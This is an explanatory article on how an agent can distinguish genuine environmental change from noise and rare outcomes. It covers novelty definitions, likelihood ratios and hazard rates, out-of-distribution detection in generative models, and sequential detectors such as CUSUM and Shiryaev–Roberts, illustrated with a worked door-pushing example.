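# How an agent can tell a changed environment from noise and rare outcomes

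## What separates a changed world from an unlucky run?

An agent that plans under uncertainty uses a model that assigns probabilities to the outcomes of its actions. When it gets results that the model makes unlikely, it has to judge whether it was unlucky or the world no longer matches the model. Suppose a robot's model gives a 90% chance that a certain door will open when the robot pushes it, and the robot has just failed to open it three times in a row. Chance alone could produce that run, but so could a swollen frame or a new lock, in which case the 90% figure is out of date and every route through the door relies on a wrong probability. The robot has only its record of successes and failures to decide whether to push again or change its plan.

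### What the model contains, and how it can be wrong

A stochastic model of actions lists the *states* the world can be in (door closed, door open), the *actions* the agent can take, and the probability of each possible next state for every pair of state and action. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a kit for building small test worlds on a grid, uses the simpler version without chance, in which the state, the agent's action and whatever the other characters do determine the next state. For example, the action "break" turns an oak tree into two logs and does nothing to an object that cannot break. By contrast, in the lecture slides *Probabilistic robotics*, a robot that tries to close an open door succeeds in 90% of cases, and in the other 10% the door stays open. The running example uses the same odds for opening.

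If a robot's model gives a door a 90% chance of opening, one failure does not contradict it. The model is wrong when its probabilities differ from the rates at which outcomes really occur, for instance when the door opens only two times in ten. Goel and colleagues count the dynamics of a world as changed if at least one pair of state and action leads somewhere new. A stochastic model can be tested the same way, by checking whether any pair has new outcome probabilities. One wrong entry is enough, so the robot's model may be right about every corridor in the building and wrong about one door. The robot can't tell the door's rate of opening from a single attempt, because it only sees whether the door opened.

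Often the agent can't even be certain what the outcome was. In Cornell's *Motion models*, a robotics lecture with a similar door, the sensor recognises an open door with probability 0.6 and a closed one with probability 0.8. If the robot in the running example used that sensor, and someone shut the door again after each attempt, it would read "closed" after 44% of its pushes, mostly because it misread a door that did open. Three "closed" readings in a row would have a probability of about 8.5%, which is too high to conclude that the door has changed. With a perfect sensor, the probability would be 0.1%.

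### Five explanations of the same three failures

The most ordinary explanation for an unexpected result is *noise*, the variation in outcomes that an unchanged process produces. A door that opens nine times in ten fails one time in ten, so a robot that took every failure as a sign of change would raise frequent false alarms. A *rare outcome* is a result that the same unchanged process produces with low but non-zero probability. Three straight failures are an example. The probability that any given three pushes all fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, if the pushes are independent. Noise and rare outcomes differ only in degree, and a rare outcome becomes likely over enough attempts. A robot that pushes the door a thousand times has a 59% chance of at least one run of three failures, even if the door never changes.

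*AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) uses "contextual novelty" for a familiar thing that turns up where it is very improbable, such as a deer in a crowded city street. This label doesn't help an agent decide whether to replace its model, because a deer may appear every few years in a city that hasn't changed.

An *anomaly* has a cause outside the usual process, but the cause goes away. Suppose somebody leaned against the far side of the door for a minute while the robot pushed. The three failures then had nothing to do with the 10%, and by the afternoon the door is as it was. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues define anomalies as isolated deviations from what an agent expects, and novelties as sustained changes. This distinction is hard to apply at first because the first minute of a lasting change looks just like an anomaly, and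 only later attempts can show that the change persists.

An agent needs a new model when it meets *novelty*, a particular kind of change in the process that produces its observations. The term's full definition comes from SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder and colleagues, who took part, give it as a "sudden, unannounced, and persistent change" in the things an agent deals with and in how they behave. "Persistent" excludes temporary obstacles such as the person leaning on the door. "Sudden" excludes concept drift, in which a model gradually becomes outdated as the data shift, and for which periodic retraining on fresh data often suffices. "Unannounced" means that the agent has to infer the change from its own observations. The programme summary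 on DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page mentions fluctuating weather among the conditions to which AI systems adapt badly, but such weather isn't novelty by this definition if the climate is unchanged.

Novelty can be subtle or even invisible. In *NovGrid* (2022), another grid world, a door starts to need a different key, but the best route stays the same length. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) covers objects that look the same as earlier ones but behave differently once something touches them, such as a tennis ball with more bounce. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which is about agents that work through a computer's command line, includes the example of a tool whose behaviour drifts silently. The robot's door is a similar case, since a swollen frame may look like any other until the robot pushes the door.

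The remaining possibility is that the model was wrong from the start. The 90% may have come from doors at the factory, while this door has opened two times in ten since it was installed, so nothing has changed. Definitions differ on whether this counts as novelty. SAIL-ON's original announcement, as quoted in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025), covered situations that violate "implicit or explicit assumptions about an agent's model of the external world", which includes assumptions that were always false. The later wording requires an event. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective co-written by a DARPA official, includes both sudden changes and the use of an agent in conditions that its designers did not foresee. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in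 General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) defines novelty as a difference between two environments, here the factory's doors and this one, whether or not any agent ever experienced a switch from one to the other.

The distinction matters because it determines which of the robot's data are still useful. If the door changed on Tuesday, Monday's successes are misleading and the robot should set them aside, but if the door was always like this, every attempt counts equally. OTACON, the system that Holder, Eaves and colleagues built for smart homes, therefore estimates when a change happened as well as whether one did, and uses that date to adapt. The robot's record can help it tell the two cases apart. A robot that succeeded in 900 of 1,000 earlier attempts at this door has good evidence that its model was about right until recently, while one that has just arrived and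 failed its first three attempts does not.

### Novelty in the world, in the observations and in the agent

So far it has been easy to distinguish "the door changed" from "the robot saw something odd" only because the story was told from outside. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) builds this distinction into its definitions. The agent has no direct access to the state of the world. A *perceptual operator*, meaning the sensors plus any processing of their signals, turns that state into an observation, which the agent combines with its own internal state to pick an action. The framework also includes a record of every world state the agent has met so far, which is kept for an outside judge and is not part of the agent's memory.

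Something is novel if it differs from everything in the record by more than a set threshold. There are three kinds of novelty, depending on where one makes the comparison. A *world novelty* is a state of the world unlike all earlier ones. An *observation novelty* is a state whose sensor readings are unlike all earlier ones. An *agent novelty* occurs when the agent cannot match its input to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a special state reserved for the unknown. Whoever sets up the task must supply the measure of difference and the threshold, so the framework describes a family of theories.

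Boult and colleagues allow the description of the world to include probabilities, so a shift in those probabilities can be a world novelty even when no new object or event appears. The robot at the stuck door has already seen hundreds of failed pushes, so without probabilities in the description, a door that went from opening nine times in ten to two times in ten would not count as novel.

The three kinds can occur together or separately, and the researchers name the combinations.

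| Name | Definition | At the door |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous novelty | World, observation and agent novelty at once | The frame has swollen, failures pile up, and the robot registers a change |
| Imperceptible novelty | The world is novel, the observation is not | Someone has fitted a new lock that works exactly like the old one |
| Faux novelty | The world is not novel, but the observation or the agent's state is | The door is as before, and a camera fault makes it look strange |
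| Ignored novelty | The world or the observation is novel, and the agent does not register it | Failures pile up and the robot carries on as if the odds were 90% |

The third row relates to a question from the start of the paper: if the world has not changed, and a random sensor error leads the agent to an unexpected state, is that novel? Under the paper's definitions, a transmission glitch can make a static scene that the agent has viewed before novel as an observation, but the scene itself has not changed, so the glitch is a faux novelty.

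A sensor that breaks permanently is harder to classify. Boult and colleagues include the sensor's settings in the world state, so a lasting fault can count as a change in the world. Holder, Eaves and colleagues also treat lasting faults as changes in their smart-home tests. One of their novelties switches off every sensor in a room. In another, a fall in temperature triggers motion sensors with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15%. Each of those false readings is an ordinary sensor error, and the novelty is the new rule that keeps producing them.

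Only an oracle with access to the true states of the world can say for certain that a world novelty has occurred. The agent has only its observations, and it can't judge reliably from outcomes. Boult and colleagues define the *regret* of an action as its loss minus the loss of the best possible action. They warn that an agent can only approximate regret, because the best decision on limited data can still end badly. For example, pushing a door with a 90% success rate was a sound choice on all three occasions if the rate was still 90%.

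### Two errors, and why no rule removes both

An agent that must decide from such evidence whether its environment has changed can make two kinds of error. It can raise a *false alarm*, declaring a change when nothing has changed, or it can detect a real change late. The *detection delay* is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. SAIL-ON's evaluators scored the two errors separately, as the fraction of test runs with a premature alarm and the number of instances that passed before a correct alarm.

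A false alarm makes the robot abandon a good plan and take a longer route or call a technician to a working door. The robot may also replace a good model with a bad one, since a model refitted to only three failures estimates the door's success rate as zero.

If the alarm comes late, the robot keeps shoving at a jammed door until the lock breaks or the delivery arrives too late to be useful. Kejriwal and Thomas built a Monopoly simulator that can switch the game from two dice to as many as five. With more dice, players are less likely to land on consecutive properties of one colour, so owning the group brings in less expected income. An agent that misses the change keeps buying houses that earn less than it thinks. Whether a late alarm is worse than a false one depends on the task. The robot should be quick to suspect the door if the detour takes a minute and the lock is fragile, but it can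 try again if the detour takes an hour and pushing is harmless.

No detection rule for the door can avoid both false alarms and late ones. Suppose the changed door opens two times in ten. The old door can produce any sequence of successes and failures that the changed door can, only more or less often. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is the basic measure of evidence for a change. Any sequence that triggers an alarm will sometimes come from the unchanged door, making the alarm false, and any sequence that doesn't will sometimes come from the changed door, making the alarm late. Eliminating false alarms completely would require never raising an alarm, and eliminating delay would require raising one after every push.

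Between those extremes, the robot can reduce false alarms only by taking longer to detect a real change. If it declares a change after two straight failures, it will raise a false alarm after 110 attempts on average when the door is unchanged, and it will detect a door that now opens only two times in ten after about 2.8 attempts. If it waits for three straight failures, the averages rise to 1,110 attempts for a false alarm and about 4.8 for detecting the change.

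An agent can detect a change with no risk of a false alarm only when the new world can produce an outcome that the old one could not. Two dice never total more than 12, but three dice total 13 or more on about a quarter of rolls, so a Monopoly player who sees one such total has proof that the game has changed. Kejriwal and Thomas also mention a biased die as a possible novelty. A fair pair can roll every total that a loaded pair can, so the player again risks a false alarm.

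## How much does one surprising outcome prove?

A push at the 90% door has a 10% chance of failing. The robot can't tell from this figure alone whether the door has changed, because an unchanged door often produces improbable results.

### Why a low probability is not enough

Suppose the robot pushes an unchanged door 100 times and fails on ten pushes. The probability of that exact sequence of successes and failures is 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about one in 130 trillion. This isn't a sign of change, since the model predicts about ten failures in 100. Every other sequence is improbable too. Even the most probable one, 100 successes in a row, has a probability of about one in 38,000.

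The *surprisal* of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability under the old model. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and at this door a success has 0.15 bits and a failure 3.3. Surprisals of independent outcomes add up, so three failures come to about 10 bits and the ordinary record of 100 pushes to about 47. The total grows by 0.47 bits per push on average even if the door never changes, so a large total may only mean that the robot has been pushing for a long time.

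Data support a new hypothesis to the extent that it explains them better than the old one does. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the new model's probability for the data by the old model's. Suppose a changed door opens six times in ten, a milder change than the earlier drop to two in ten. Each failure then has a ratio of 0.4/0.1 = 4, which favours a change, and each success has a ratio of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, which counts slightly against one. Ratios of independent outcomes multiply. For three failures, the new model gives 0.064 and the old one 0.001, so the ratio is 64. For the 100 pushes with ten failures, the ratio is about one to 6.7 billion. That is overwhelming evidence against this change, even though the sequence was far less probable than three failures in a row.

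No model can give the data a probability above 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a rival model can't exceed 1 divided by the probability the old model gave the data. If the old model gives each attempt to open a door an independent 10% chance of failure, one failure can favour a rival by a factor of at most 10. Three failures in a row can favour a rival by a factor of at most 1,000, and they reach that limit only if the rival model is that the door has jammed for good.

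### From a likelihood ratio to a probability of change

If doors rarely change, it may still be more likely that this one hasn't changed, even with a likelihood ratio of 64. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a change before seeing the data by the likelihood ratio to give the odds afterward. Odds are the probability of a change divided by the probability of no change. The starting odds come from the *hazard rate*, the assumed probability that the world changes at any one step.

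Suppose the hazard rate is 1 in 1,000 per push, and the robot sees three failures after a long run of successes. If the door could only have changed just before the first failure, the odds of a change would be 64/1,000, or a probability of about 6%.

However, the door could have changed at other moments, so the robot has to add up the ratios for all of them. If the door changed one push earlier, the changed door must also have produced the last success, so the ratio falls to 64 × 2/3, or about 43. Two pushes earlier gives about 28, and so on back through the successes. Together with the original 64, these ratios add up to 192. The door could also have changed between the first and second failures, which gives 16, or between the second and third, which gives 4. The total is 212. Multiplying by 1/1,000 gives odds of about 0.21, so the chance that the door has changed is only about 17%, and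 the chance that the robot was just unlucky is about 83%. After just one failure, the same calculation gives about a 1% chance that the door has changed.

The answer depends heavily on the hazard rate. The table gives the chance of a change after three failures, for three hazard rates and three kinds of changed door.

| The changed door opens | Hazard rate 1 in 100 | Hazard rate 1 in 1,000 | Hazard rate 1 in 100,000 |
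|---|---|---|---|
| Six times in ten | 68% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Two times in ten | 88% | 42% | 0.7% |
| Never | 92% | 53% | 1.1% |

These figures are calculated as if a change were equally likely at every moment. A more exact calculation, which allows for the chance that the door had already changed, shifts them by at most about one percentage point.

Two robots can therefore see the same three failures, reason correctly, and disagree about whether to call a technician. They can't settle the disagreement from those failures alone, because they need another source for the hazard rate, such as the building's maintenance records. If the building's doors receive a total of 1,000 pushes a day and one door changes about every hundred days, the hazard rate is 1 in 100,000 per push. At that rate, the robot would need eight straight failures before a drop to six in ten became more likely than not, compared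 with five at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

### Impossible observations

None of these figures reaches 100%, because an unchanged door can always fail three times in a row. An *impossible observation* is one that has probability zero under the old model, such as a total of 13 from two dice. If the new model allows the observation, the likelihood ratio has zero in its denominator, and a single instance turns any starting odds above zero for the new model into certainty.

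*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to score agents on AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. In one kind of task, a rule changes partway through and the agent has to name the step at which it changed. Chance plays a part in 17 of the worlds, so the correct step could otherwise be disputed. The paper defines it as the first step at which the sequence of observations so far has zero probability under the original world. An agent gets full marks for naming that step or the one before it, nothing for an earlier step, and partial credit for a later one.

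This gives every test a single correct answer, but it leaves out changes like the one at the door, which never produce an impossible observation. The agents also had to learn the rules by exploring, so they could not be sure whether an event they had never seen was impossible or only rare. Even an agent that has proof of a change may not act on it. In another of the benchmark's tasks, which asks for the missing part of a picture, Warrier and colleagues found that reasoning models from 2025 often kept predicting from their old rules after recognising that new observations contradicted them.

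A model that gives many outcomes a probability of exactly zero is brittle in practice, although it would let an agent be certain of many changes. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

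Setting a probability to exactly zero can make an agent either unable to learn or too quick to change its mind. If the robot sets the hazard rate to zero, the odds of a change stay at zero however many times the push fails, because zero multiplied by any finite ratio is still zero. If it gives probability zero to an outcome that its sensor can report by mistake, a single misreading is enough to make it reject a correct model. If every model in its list rules out an observation, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero, so the robot gets no answer. Similarly, in Boult and colleagues' framework, an unexpected observation can put an agent into an unexpected internal state such as a crash.

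The usual remedy is to replace zero probabilities with small ones. Suppose a camera reads the dice and wrongly reports a total of 13 or more once in 10,000 rolls. Three dice produce such a total on 26% of rolls, so one sighting has a likelihood ratio of about 2,600. If the odds that someone has added a die start at 1 to 1,000, one sighting raises them to 2.6 to 1, a chance of about 72%. A second sighting raises them to about 6,700 to 1, provided that the misreadings are independent. The agent is no longer certain after one sighting, but it is nearly certain after two, and a single misreading no longer forces it to change its model.

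Counting can also produce zero probabilities, as when the robot refits its model to three failures alone. Laplace's *rule of succession* avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which puts the chance of success at (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%. The estimate is crude, but it leaves success possible.

### Testing one model or comparing two

So far we have assumed that the robot knows how a changed door would behave, but it can also test its model without specifying an alternative. The standard tool is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the model is right. For three failures in three pushes, the p-value is 0.1%. People often misread this as the chance that the door is unchanged, which is much higher. With a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance is 83% if a changed door would open six times in ten, and 47%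 even if a changed door would never open.

A p-value also depends on what counts as "extreme". The probability of the exact sequence doesn't help, as the example of the 100 pushes showed, so the tester has to choose a feature of the data to compare. If that feature is the number of failures, ten or more in 100 has a p-value of 55%, which correctly suggests that the record is ordinary.

In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed checking a model by working out the distribution of data it would have predicted in advance, including any uncertainty about its parameters, and seeing how far out in that distribution the real data fall. Donald Rubin, Andrew Gelman and others later developed *posterior predictive checks*, which fit the model to the data first, then simulate many new data sets from it and compare some feature of the real data with the same feature in the simulations. Suppose the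 robot's ten failures all came in the last ten pushes. The total still perfectly fits a door that opens 90% of the time, but almost none of the simulated records would contain ten failures in a row, so a check on the longest run of failures would reveal the problem. The main weakness of these checks is that they use the same data to fit the model and to test it. A model that has already adjusted to unusual data can pass when it should fail.

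The argument for testing the model alone is that an agent can't list every way its world might change, and a comparison can only find the changes on the list. Suppose the robot compares the 90% door only with a 60% door, and then someone props the door open. The robot will take 100 straight successes as very strong evidence that nothing has changed, because each success favours 90% over 60%. A test that looks for too few failures as well as too many would flag this run, since a 90% door produces 100 straight successes in only about one of every 38,000 sets of 100 attempts.

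The argument for comparing models is that an agent can't work out what to believe from a flag alone. A p-value doesn't reflect how common changes are or whether another model would explain the outcome better. A test without an alternative model still makes assumptions about which changes to expect, because it depends on the feature the tester chose. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) cites a proof that no test can separate a known source of data from an unspecified source of outliers better than chance. Any test that detects some changes must miss others, as a robot that only looks for extra failures misses a propped door.

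The two methods serve different purposes, and Box wanted both. He described science as alternating between criticism, which checks whether the current model is adequate, and estimation, which works out a model's parameters, taking the model as given. A small p-value gives the robot good reason to look for an explanation, such as the propped door. Once it has one, the likelihood ratio and the hazard rate determine how seriously to take it.

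### When unfamiliar data look more probable

A test that flags only improbable data can also miss unfamiliar data, because unfamiliar data may get a higher probability than familiar data. The best-known examples come from *deep generative models*, neural networks that learn a probability distribution over complex data such as images. Many researchers had expected a good model of this kind to recognise unfamiliar images by their low probability.

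Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea with a model called Glow. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. They measured *bits per dimension*, which is roughly an image's surprisal divided by the number of values that describe it, so a lower figure means a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model's surprisal was about 3,300 bits lower for the average house number than for the average new photograph.

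The same effect appeared in a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing, which gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, and in two other types of generative model. But a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers, so the effect occurred in only one direction.

The same group proposed an explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019). A model's most probable outcomes need not be the ones it usually produces. At the 90% door, 100 straight successes is the most probable single sequence, but a robot will almost never see it, because it is only one sequence and there are trillions with about ten failures. The *typical set* of a distribution contains the sequences whose average surprisal is close to the distribution's *entropy*, which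 is its long-run average surprisal. The door's entropy is 0.47 bits per push, while 100 straight successes average 0.15 bits, so that run is outside the typical set.

The same thing happens with a bell curve in many dimensions. Its density, the probability per unit of volume, is highest at the centre. But there is so much more volume further out that nearly all samples fall in a thin shell about √d standard deviations from the centre, where d is the number of dimensions. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that an all-black image had the highest density of any image they had given the clothing model, though the model never generated one. House numbers might also have a high density but lie outside the region where the model's samples fall.

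Their test therefore flags a batch of images if its average surprisal is too far from that of the training data in either direction. The test doesn't assume a particular kind of change, and the researchers accept that this generality makes it miss some changes. With the photograph model, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while raising false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches. On CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs with more categories, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the surprisals of faces and of ordinary photographs overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could have separated them.

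Later researchers disagreed about the cause. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), by Jie Ren and colleagues, attributes the effect to background statistics that have little to do with an image's subject. They divided the model's likelihood by that of a second model of the background alone, which improved detection on images and genetic sequences. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the effect appears particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues, consistent with the idea of typical sets, that simple images can occupy a region so thin that it holds very little probability even where the density is high.

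*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a challenge to the typical-set account that attributes the failures to estimation error, meaning that the models learned the wrong distribution. As Le Lan and Dinh explain, this view assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap. A perfect model would then give every house number a density of zero, so any high density must be the model's mistake. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest random noise in the pixels makes the two collections overlap. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that its generalised version of the typical-set test worked well on the earlier examples, and concludes that the failures are not clear proof of badly fitted models.

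Le Lan and Dinh's own objection applies even to a perfect model. Density depends on the scale used to describe the data. Stretching part of the scale spreads the same probability over more room and lowers the density there, although the data haven't changed. They prove that a suitable change of scale can give every point any chosen density, or make the density equal everywhere, in which case neither a low-density rule nor the typical-set test can distinguish between points. A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of scale multiplies both by the same factor at any given point.

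A similar problem arises with the door, though its outcomes have probabilities rather than densities. Suppose the robot starts recording which of ten positions the door jammed in, and all ten are equally likely before and after a change. Under the old model, the probability of three particular failures falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million, and their surprisal doubles from 10 bits to 20. The positions give the robot no new evidence about whether the door changed, because recording them divides the probability under both models by 1,000 and leaves the likelihood ratio at 64.

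## How does a change detector add up evidence?

Even a test that rarely gives a false alarm will eventually give one if the agent repeats it after every observation. If a door still opens on 90% of pushes, a technician who pushes it exactly three times has only a 0.1% chance of seeing three failures. A robot that checks its last three results after every push will raise a false alarm about once every 1,110 pushes, or nearly once a day at 1,000 pushes a day.

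A robot that tests its whole record after each push will still raise a false alarm eventually, even if the door never changes. Suppose it raises an alarm the first time the p-value of its total number of failures falls below 5%. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far running totals stray from their averages, the total will eventually stray far enough to trigger the alarm. A stricter level, such as 0.1%, only postpones the false alarm.

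The three-failure rule also discards most of the evidence. In the sequence F F S F F S F F, where F is a failure and S a success, six of the eight pushes fail. An unchanged door fails at least six times in only about one of every 43,000 sets of eight pushes, but the rule doesn't trigger because no three failures come in a row.

The earliest detectors had the same weakness. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart introduced control charts for factories, which raise an alarm when a single measurement falls outside set limits. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call this weakness "information loss", since the chart ignores everything before the latest measurement. At the door, one failure is only 4 times as likely after a drop to 60% as before it, so a rule based on one push must either raise an alarm at every failure or never raise one. Moustakides (2014), in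 *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, proves that the chart is the best rule for maximising the chance of catching a change immediately, though not for keeping the average delay short.

Better detectors accumulate likelihood ratios. The ones below assume that the agent knows both the old and the new model. In this example, a door opens nine times in ten under the old model and six times in ten under the new one. A failure is therefore 4 times as likely under the new model as under the old, and a success is 2/3 as likely. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying these ratios, so with natural logarithms each failure adds 1.386 to the total and each success subtracts 0.405.

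### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, decides between two models without fixing the number of observations in advance. The robot starts a sum at zero and updates it after each push:

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + ln(new model's probability of the outcome / old model's probability of the outcome)

The robot declares the door changed if the sum reaches an upper threshold, declares it unchanged if the sum reaches a lower one, and otherwise keeps pushing. If the robot accepts a 0.1% risk of each kind of error, the thresholds are about +6.91 and −6.91. Five straight failures or 18 straight successes would be enough for a decision, and a mixed record would take longer.

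The robot can check this test after every push and still keep the chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit, which isn't true of a repeated p-value. If the door is unchanged, the average likelihood ratio of a push is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3, which is exactly 1. The running product of the ratios therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000, even if the game goes on forever. The sum is the logarithm of this product, so if the door is unchanged, the chance that the sum ever exceeds a threshold h is at most e⁻ʰ. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) proves this bound.

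Wald's test assumes that the door either changed before the first push or never will. Suppose the robot keeps the sum running without a lower threshold and sees an ordinary record of 90 successes and ten failures. The sum is then about −22.6. If the door's success rate then drops to 60%, the sum rises by only 0.311 per push on average, so it takes about 73 pushes to return to zero. The old successes delay the alarm, even though they are not evidence about whether the door changed later.

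### CUSUM and its reset at zero

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced the *cumulative sum* procedure, or CUSUM, for monitoring industrial processes. It uses the same sum as Wald's test but never lets it fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(new / old)), starting from W₀ = 0

The robot raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. There is no lower threshold, because a door that has not changed yet may still change later.

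The reset discards evidence that has become irrelevant. If the sum since some past push is negative, the outcomes since then fit the old model better than the new one, so the robot can explain its record better by supposing that any change began later. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) shows that the reset makes W equal to the largest log likelihood ratio over every possible starting time. CUSUM therefore compares "no change" with a change at the starting time that best fits the outcomes, while storing only one number.

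The sum's average movement also explains why the reset works. While the door is unchanged, each push lowers the sum by 0.226 on average, so W keeps returning to zero. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) compares zero to a reflecting barrier. W is therefore usually near zero when the door changes, whether that happens after ten pushes or ten thousand. After the change, each push raises the sum by 0.311 on average.

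If the threshold for the door is ln 1000, or 6.91, the detector raises an alarm on the eighth push of the sequence that the three-failure rule missed.

| Push | Outcome | Added | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | +1.386 | 1.386 |
| 2 | F | +1.386 | 2.773 |
| 3 | S | −0.405 | 2.367 |
| 4 | F | +1.386 | 3.753 |
| 5 | F | +1.386 | 5.140 |
| 6 | S | −0.405 | 4.734 |
| 7 | F | +1.386 | 6.121 |
| 8 | F | +1.386 | 7.507 |

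The two successes lowered W without erasing the earlier failures. If four successes had followed the first failure, W would have fallen to −0.236 and been reset to zero. CUSUM's best estimate of when the change happened is the last time W was at zero. Here that was before the first push, so the estimate is that the door had changed by then.

The three-failure rule is also a CUSUM, but its new model is that the door has jammed for good. Under that model, a failure has a ratio of 1/0.1 = 10 and adds ln 10 = 2.303 to W, while a success is impossible and resets W to zero. Three failures in a row bring W to exactly ln 1000. The rule is therefore a sensible detector for a jammed door, but it misses F F S F F S F F because a jammed door could not have produced those two successes.

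### Adding up every possible date

CUSUM keeps only the most favourable date for the change. Albert Shiryaev's rule, from the 1960s, considers all possible dates and calculates the probability that the change has already happened. It needs a hazard rate, written ρ, and it has two steps for each push. If p is the current probability that the door has changed, the robot first allows for a change since the last push:

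q = p + (1 − p)ρ

It then applies Bayes' rule to the outcome, whose likelihood ratio is L:

new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q)

The robot raises an alarm when p reaches a chosen level, such as 99%. If p starts at zero and the hazard rate is 1 in 1,000, q is 0.001 on the first push, and a failure on that push raises p to 0.4%.

If the hazard rate is constant, the time until the change has a geometric distribution, so a door that has worked for ten years is exactly as likely to change at the next push as one installed yesterday. Xie and colleagues note that this assumption keeps the calculation simple. But the assumption is a poor fit for a hinge that wears out, whose hazard rate should rise with age.

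The *Shiryaev–Roberts* statistic removes the hazard rate. It comes from dividing the odds of a change by ρ and then letting ρ shrink towards zero, which leaves the recursion

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × L, starting from R₀ = 0

The 1 stands for a new candidate date for the change, just before this push. R is the sum of the likelihood ratios for all possible dates, weighted equally. During a long run of successes, R settles at 2, because (1 + 2) × 2/3 = 2. Three failures then raise it to 12, 52 and 212, the total that came up earlier. Multiplying that total by the hazard rate gave the odds of a change. In the same situation, CUSUM keeps only the largest ratio, 64, as its logarithm, 4.16.

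The next table shows the results of all three detectors on the same eight pushes. It gives CUSUM's evidence as a likelihood ratio, eᵂ, so that it can be compared with R.

| Push | Outcome | CUSUM (eᵂ) | Shiryaev–Roberts (R) | Shiryaev's probability, hazard rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | 4 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 2 | F | 16 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 3 | S | 10.7 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 4 | F | 42.7 | 60 | 5.7% |
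| 5 | F | 171 | 244 | 19.7% |
| 6 | S | 114 | 163 | 14.1% |
| 7 | F | 455 | 657 | 39.8% |
| 8 | F | 1,820 | 2,633 | 72.6% |

With a threshold of 1,000, both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts raise the alarm on the eighth push, when the probability of a change is 73%. A robot that waits for a 99% probability would need three more failures in a row. After a long run of successes, however, Shiryaev–Roberts would raise the alarm one push before CUSUM, because R would start at 2 and pass 1,000 on the seventh push. At the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts never raises its first alarm later than CUSUM, because a sum of positive ratios is at least as large as its largest term.

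### Why a threshold of h gives at least eʰ observations

If nothing ever changes, a CUSUM with threshold h runs for at least eʰ observations on average before it raises a false alarm. With γ for the mean time to false alarm, γ ≥ eʰ. A threshold of ln 1000 therefore guarantees an average of at least 1,000 pushes between the start and a false alarm. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) sets out the standard proof, which goes through the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic:

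1. If the door is unchanged, L averages 1. Since Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × L, the average of Rₙ given everything so far is Rₙ₋₁ + 1.
2. R therefore grows by exactly one per push on average, and Rₙ − n has no tendency to rise or fall. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.
3. By the optional stopping theorem, this stays true if the robot stops at its first alarm. The average value of R at the alarm equals the average number of pushes before it.
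4. If the alarm threshold for R is eʰ, then R is at least eʰ at the alarm, so the average number of pushes is at least eʰ too.
5. When W is above zero, eᵂ is one of the terms that add up to R. CUSUM can't reach h before R reaches eʰ, so its average wait is at least as long.

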